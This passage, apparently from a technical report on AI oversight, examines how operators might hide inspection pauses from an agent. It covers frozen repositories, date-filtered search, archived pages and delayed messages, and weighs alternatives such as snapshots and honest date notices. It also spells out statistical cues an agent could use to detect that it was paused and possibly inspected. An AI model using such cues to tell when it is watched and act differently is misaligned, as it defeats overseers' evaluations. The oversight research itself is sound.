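| Mail and chat | The organisation | Delayed delivery | Colleagues wait longer for answers | Dates, reminders, remarks in the text |
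| Public web | Site owners | Recorded pages, or no access | None, but the agent loses pages it may need | Missing pages, pages with parts from different dates |

If the agent works with other agents, the operator can also pause the whole team.

### Stopping everything at the same moment

To hide a pause completely, the operator has to freeze everything the agent can read, all at the same moment. Suppose the operator copies the repository at 15:00 and the inbox at 15:10. At 15:05 a colleague merges a fix and emails the agent about it. The agent then resumes with two accurate copies that never existed together, because the inbox contains an email about a fix that is missing from the repository.

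Emulab shows that a consistent stop is possible for a closed network:

1. The computers synchronise their clocks to within about 0.2 milliseconds.
2. The software tells every computer to stop at a set time.
3. At that time, each computer stops its programs and its clock together. Only the code that saves its state keeps running.
4. Machines that simulate slow network links save the data that was in transit.
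5. When every computer has finished, a signal restarts them all, and their clocks continue from where they stopped.

A program's clock on this network shows no missing time, and no other computer has got ahead of it. A stop leaves only tiny traces in the timing of events. Burtsev and colleagues ran a program that repeatedly slept and then read the clock. Its timing was usually accurate to within 28 microseconds, and to within 80 around a stop. A calculation that normally took 237 milliseconds was off by up to 27 milliseconds, while just listing a directory elsewhere on the same machine added 5 to 7 milliseconds. Data packets that normally arrived 18 microseconds apart arrived 330 to 5,801 microseconds apart when the network stopped between them.

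These traces come from stopping and restarting, so they probably don't grow with the length of the pause. An agent that noticed them might suspect it had been stopped, but it could not tell from them how long the pause lasted.

Emulab's method changes the operating system on each computer. *VNsnap Tech Report* (2009) describes a system that takes snapshots of a virtual network from outside, without modifying the software running in it. That would suit an operator who can't alter the agent's machine.

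Both systems depend on a known boundary around the network. According to Burtsev and colleagues, a connection across it causes two problems. Time has continued outside, so the two sides have different dates. The outside computer may also have moved on from an exchange that the stopped computer hasn't finished. For Emulab's file server, the researchers solved the first problem with software that converts dates in incoming data to the network's own time and dates in outgoing data back to real time. They think a general solution for every kind of outside connection is impossible.

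Most agents have many more outside connections than an Emulab experiment has. If the operator holds a hundred sources still but misses one web server that sends its time with each page, the agent can read the date from that server. Even one undated source that changes ten times a day would let the agent estimate a 43-hour pause to within about ten hours.

### Later commits in frozen repositories

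People who build tests for coding agents face much the same problem. Many tests give an agent an old version of a real project and ask it to fix a bug that the developers have since fixed. If the copy contains later commits, the agent can look up the answer. In 2025 the maintainers of SWE-bench, a widely used test of this kind, found that the code they used to hide later commits did not fully work.

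Similar leaks turned up in related tests. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes one in SWE-bench-Multilingual, where the clean-up covered only Python projects. For the others, the software had removed the link to the online repository but left later commits in the local copy. After the researchers deleted those commits, none of the eight models scored higher on the 300 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8 percentage points lower. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found later history in the public copies for SWE-Bench-Pro and estimated that it raised scores by up to 6.9%.

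Leaked commit history raises an agent's score on a patching benchmark only if the agent finds the fix and uses it. The same leak would probably be more serious for an operator trying to hide a pause, because any later commit could reveal it. Agents also search the history without being prompted. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that decided to look for the original fix before editing any code, and found it with a single search of the log.

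The fix is often on the web as well as in the repository, so blocking access to only one is not enough. In its stricter tests, Cursor replaces the project's history with a single commit and blocks the network, except for a list of registries from which programs download libraries. Even that exception could reveal to a paused agent that time has passed, because a library version released on Wednesday shows that it is at least Wednesday.

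Some tests restrict the agent's tools instead. *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents* (2026) locks each project at one commit and blocks access to its logs. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans two commands that show a project's history, and counts an otherwise successful run as a failure if the agent used either. It also bans web access, which it notes may prevent an agent from opening links or images in a bug report.

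These restrictions work for an agent that starts fresh. But if a resumed agent could read the log before the gap and now can't, the lost access reveals that something changed in between.

### Date-limited searches and archived pages

An operator who can't stop the web from changing might try to limit the agent's searches to pages from before the pause. Researchers do this when they test whether models can forecast events that have already happened. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, collecting around 100 pages per question. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff.

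They found four ways this happened:

- The owner had updated an old page. A list of missile launches first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023.
- An old article had new material around it. One from 2016 appeared beside a headline about a launch in December 2023.
- The page's own date was wrong. One gave its last update as 2020 but described events from 2023 and 2024.
- Something was missing. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a reader could infer that there had not been one.

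Leaks become more common as time passes after the cutoff. On Google, 27% of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2025, compared with 46% when it was in 2021. A two-day pause should therefore leak much less than these figures suggest. However, the headlines beside an article can change within hours, and a single headline from Wednesday would be enough to cause a leak.

Checking the content of each search result helps but doesn't solve the problem. *OracleProto* (2026) describes a forecasting test that filters results this way, but 137 of 10,000 sampled results that passed the filter still stated facts from after the cutoff. If they turn up independently at that rate, an agent that reads 50 results has about an even chance of seeing at least one.

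El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen copies of the web instead, though they did not test any. Existing archives lack many pages. According to the Internet Archive, the Wayback Machine holds about 72% of the pages in Pew's sample, and another 18% are still online but not archived. An agent limited to the archive would lose about a quarter of the pages that work today. For many others, the latest copy could be much older than the pause.

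Archived pages can also combine parts from different dates, because a page consists of many files and a crawler rarely saves them all at once. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) examines a weather forecast that the Internet Archive saved on 9 December 2004. The page had 128 other parts, such as images and advertisements. The crawler saved the earliest nearly two months before the page and the latest more than eight years after it. A satellite picture of clear skies, saved nine months after the page, appeared with icons for clouds and rain.

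A part of a page saved after the main page can still be correct. If its last-modified date is earlier than the time the crawler saved the main page, it already existed in the same form at that time. *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015) found that at most 38.7% of archived pages were consistent in this sense, and at most 17.9% were both consistent and complete. Taking parts from several archives supplied some of the missing parts but made the dates less consistent.

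An operator could avoid most of these problems by recording pages just as the pause begins, but it is hard to guess which pages the agent will want afterwards.

### An accident with false dates

Changing the dates on files to hide a pause can break software. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko graded programs that agents had written for AgentTime, their own software set the date of every submitted file to 1 January 1970. Many agents had packaged their programs with a Python tool that rejects files dated before 1980, so 14 of 47 submissions failed to build and scored zero. The researchers had to grade them again with the files dated 1 January 2000.

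An operator who resets the dates in an agent's folder risks the same kind of failure, and an agent that investigates the cause will find the false dates. It is safer to leave old dates alone and keep newer files out of the folder.

### Releasing a held source

Holding a source still only postpones the problem, because the agent will eventually need current information. When the agent resumes, the operator must either leave the source out of date by the length of the pause or update it.

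Suppose the operator pauses the agent for two hours, sets its clock back two hours and delivers every message two hours late from then on. The agent sees a normal flow of messages with plausible dates, but its colleagues wait two extra hours for every answer. If they ask three questions, each depending on the previous answer, the conversation takes six hours longer. An invitation to a call "in half an hour" arrives after the call has started.

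Keeping the agent 43 hours behind after a 43-hour pause would be absurd. If a colleague asks a question and sends a reminder after a day without an answer, both messages arrive 43 hours late. The agent will have answered the question 24 hours before the reminder arrives, so it will be reminded about a delay it has no record of.

Catching up has a different problem, which Burtsev and colleagues describe for network data. New packets have to wait behind the held ones to stay in order. Sending everything faster shortens the queue but creates an artificial burst. The same should be true of messages. The time needed to catch up is

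time to catch up = length of pause/extra speed

Two hours of held messages released 5% faster than normal take 2/0.05 = 40 hours to clear.

| Pause | 5% faster | 20% faster | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.3 hours | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 2 hours | 40 hours | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 43 hours | 36 days | 9 days | 43 hours |

Whether the agent could notice the extra speed depends on the number of held messages, H. While the queue clears, the agent receives H more messages than it would normally expect. Under the Poisson model, the normal number has a standard deviation of √(H/extra speed), so

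excess in standard deviations = √(H × extra speed)

Releasing held messages slowly hides a short pause much better than a long one. An inbox that receives 117 messages a day accumulates about ten during a two-hour pause. Releasing them 5% faster than the normal rate produces an excess of 0.7 standard deviations by the time the queue clears, which is too small to notice, but doubling the rate produces an excess of 3.1. After a 43-hour pause there are about 210 held messages, and releasing them 5% faster produces an excess of 3.2 standard deviations.

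The dates show the delay long before the numbers do. If the agent's clock is right, the first message to arrive is dated two hours earlier. If the operator has set the clock back two hours, the first dates match, but later ones move ahead of the clock by three minutes every hour. After 40 hours, they are two hours ahead. The operator could make the clock run 5% fast as well, but then an hour-long test would take 63 minutes by that clock. The operator could instead translate the date on every message, as Emulab does for its file server, but any dates in the text would stay unchanged.

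Commits are even harder to release slowly. A commit's identifier depends on its date, so changing the date changes the identifiers of that commit and every commit built on it. The agent's copy would no longer match the real repository. The operator can instead release all the commits at once, but that reveals the pause as clearly as if the operator had never held them back.

Holding sources is therefore most useful when the operator needs to hide the pause for only a short time. An operator comparing the agent's behaviour before and after an inspection might need six hours of work after the pause, and could then release everything. But even six hours without any changes might seem odd. With a repository that gets four commits a day and an inbox that gets seven questions, the agent would expect about three changes in that time, and the chance of none under the Poisson model is only 6%.

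### When still and moving sources disagree

If an operator holds only the sources that are easy to hold, the others can still reveal the gap. Suppose the coding agent resumes on Thursday with Tuesday's repository and inbox but can still read a news feed that publishes ten undated stories a day. It finds 18 new stories, which suggests a gap of about 43 hours. It would normally receive about seven commits and thirteen questions in that time, but it finds none of either.

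If the agent pooled the three sources, it would divide 18 changes by a total rate of 21 a day and estimate a gap of 21 hours, about half the true length. Freezing some of the sources would then have partly worked. An agent that compared the sources would see that they are inconsistent. If changes arrived independently, the chance of no commits and no questions in 44 hours would be about one in 600 million.

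Real changes come in bursts, which makes the silence less surprising. With bursts as strong as those in the repositories and chats described earlier, it would happen about one time in twenty. A local holiday or a fault in the mail server could also explain it. (A mistake in the assumed rates that affected all three sources equally could not, because it would leave their estimates in agreement.)

An agent can learn more from a failed attempt to hide a pause than from the pause itself. If all three sources have changed, a power cut may have caused the pause. If the news has changed but the sources the organisation controls have not, the agent has some reason to suspect that the operator held them still to hide the pause.

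Partial freezing makes more sense for an agent that can read very few sources. If an agent works on one repository and has no mail or web access, the operator may need only one carefully made copy.

### Alternatives to hiding a pause

The first alternative is to keep pauses too short to leave a trace, which means a few seconds to a few minutes at the change rates considered earlier. Few inspections are that quick, but the operator may be able to save the agent's state in that time, let the agent carry on and inspect the copy for as long as necessary. Burtsev and colleagues mention Remus, a system that can save the state of a running machine 40 times a second. Emulab has a prototype that lets users go back to any saved state and rerun the experiment from there.

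Inspecting a copy disrupts colleagues very little and requires no false dates. But the original keeps working, which is unacceptable if the operator suspects that it is doing harm. The original may also have changed by the time the inspector finishes, and the operator has to stop it again to correct it. If the inspector runs the copy, it has to be cut off from the outside, or it could answer an email that the original has already answered. The method also needs software that can save and restart the agent quickly. Coder's software takes several minutes to resume.

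A second option is to pause the agent so often that any single pause is weak evidence of an inspection. Some products already come close. Coder automatically pauses idle workspaces, and OpenAI's guide suggests that developers can stop the machine between turns. If an agent has 20 routine pauses and one inspection a week, any given pause has about a 5% chance of being the inspection.

This approach hides the reason for a pause but not the pause itself, so the agent can read current information as soon as it resumes. It also makes it easier to compare the agent's behaviour before and after an inspection. The agent may suspect an inspection after any pause, but it does so both before and after the real one, so the effect should largely cancel out.

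However, inspection pauses have to look like routine ones. Suppose half of all inspections last more than 40 hours but only one routine pause in twenty does. After a 43-hour pause, the chance that it was an inspection rises from 5% to 33%. An inspection in the middle of a task would also stand out, because Coder's software postpones the automatic pause while an agent reports that it is working. The least disruptive solution is to inspect the agent during a pause that would have happened anyway, such as a night or a weekend. Adding 20 five-minute pauses a week just for cover would waste an hour and forty minutes.

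The operator can also tell the agent the date. Then no colleague has to wait, nobody has to maintain a frozen copy, and the agent knows which information to check again. Tests by Su and colleagues showed that explicit statements work better than clues. Honesty also helps in the longer term, because an agent that has caught its operator giving a false date has reason to doubt the next one, even when it is correct.

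The main argument against telling the agent about a pause is still that knowing about an inspection may spoil the comparison, although the evidence is mixed. The operator can avoid much of the problem by giving the length of the pause without the reason. This works only if the operator never gives a reason, because an agent that usually reads "paused overnight" would notice when the explanation was missing. A standard notice after every pause, with its start and end times, would let the agent catch up without revealing whether anyone had inspected it.
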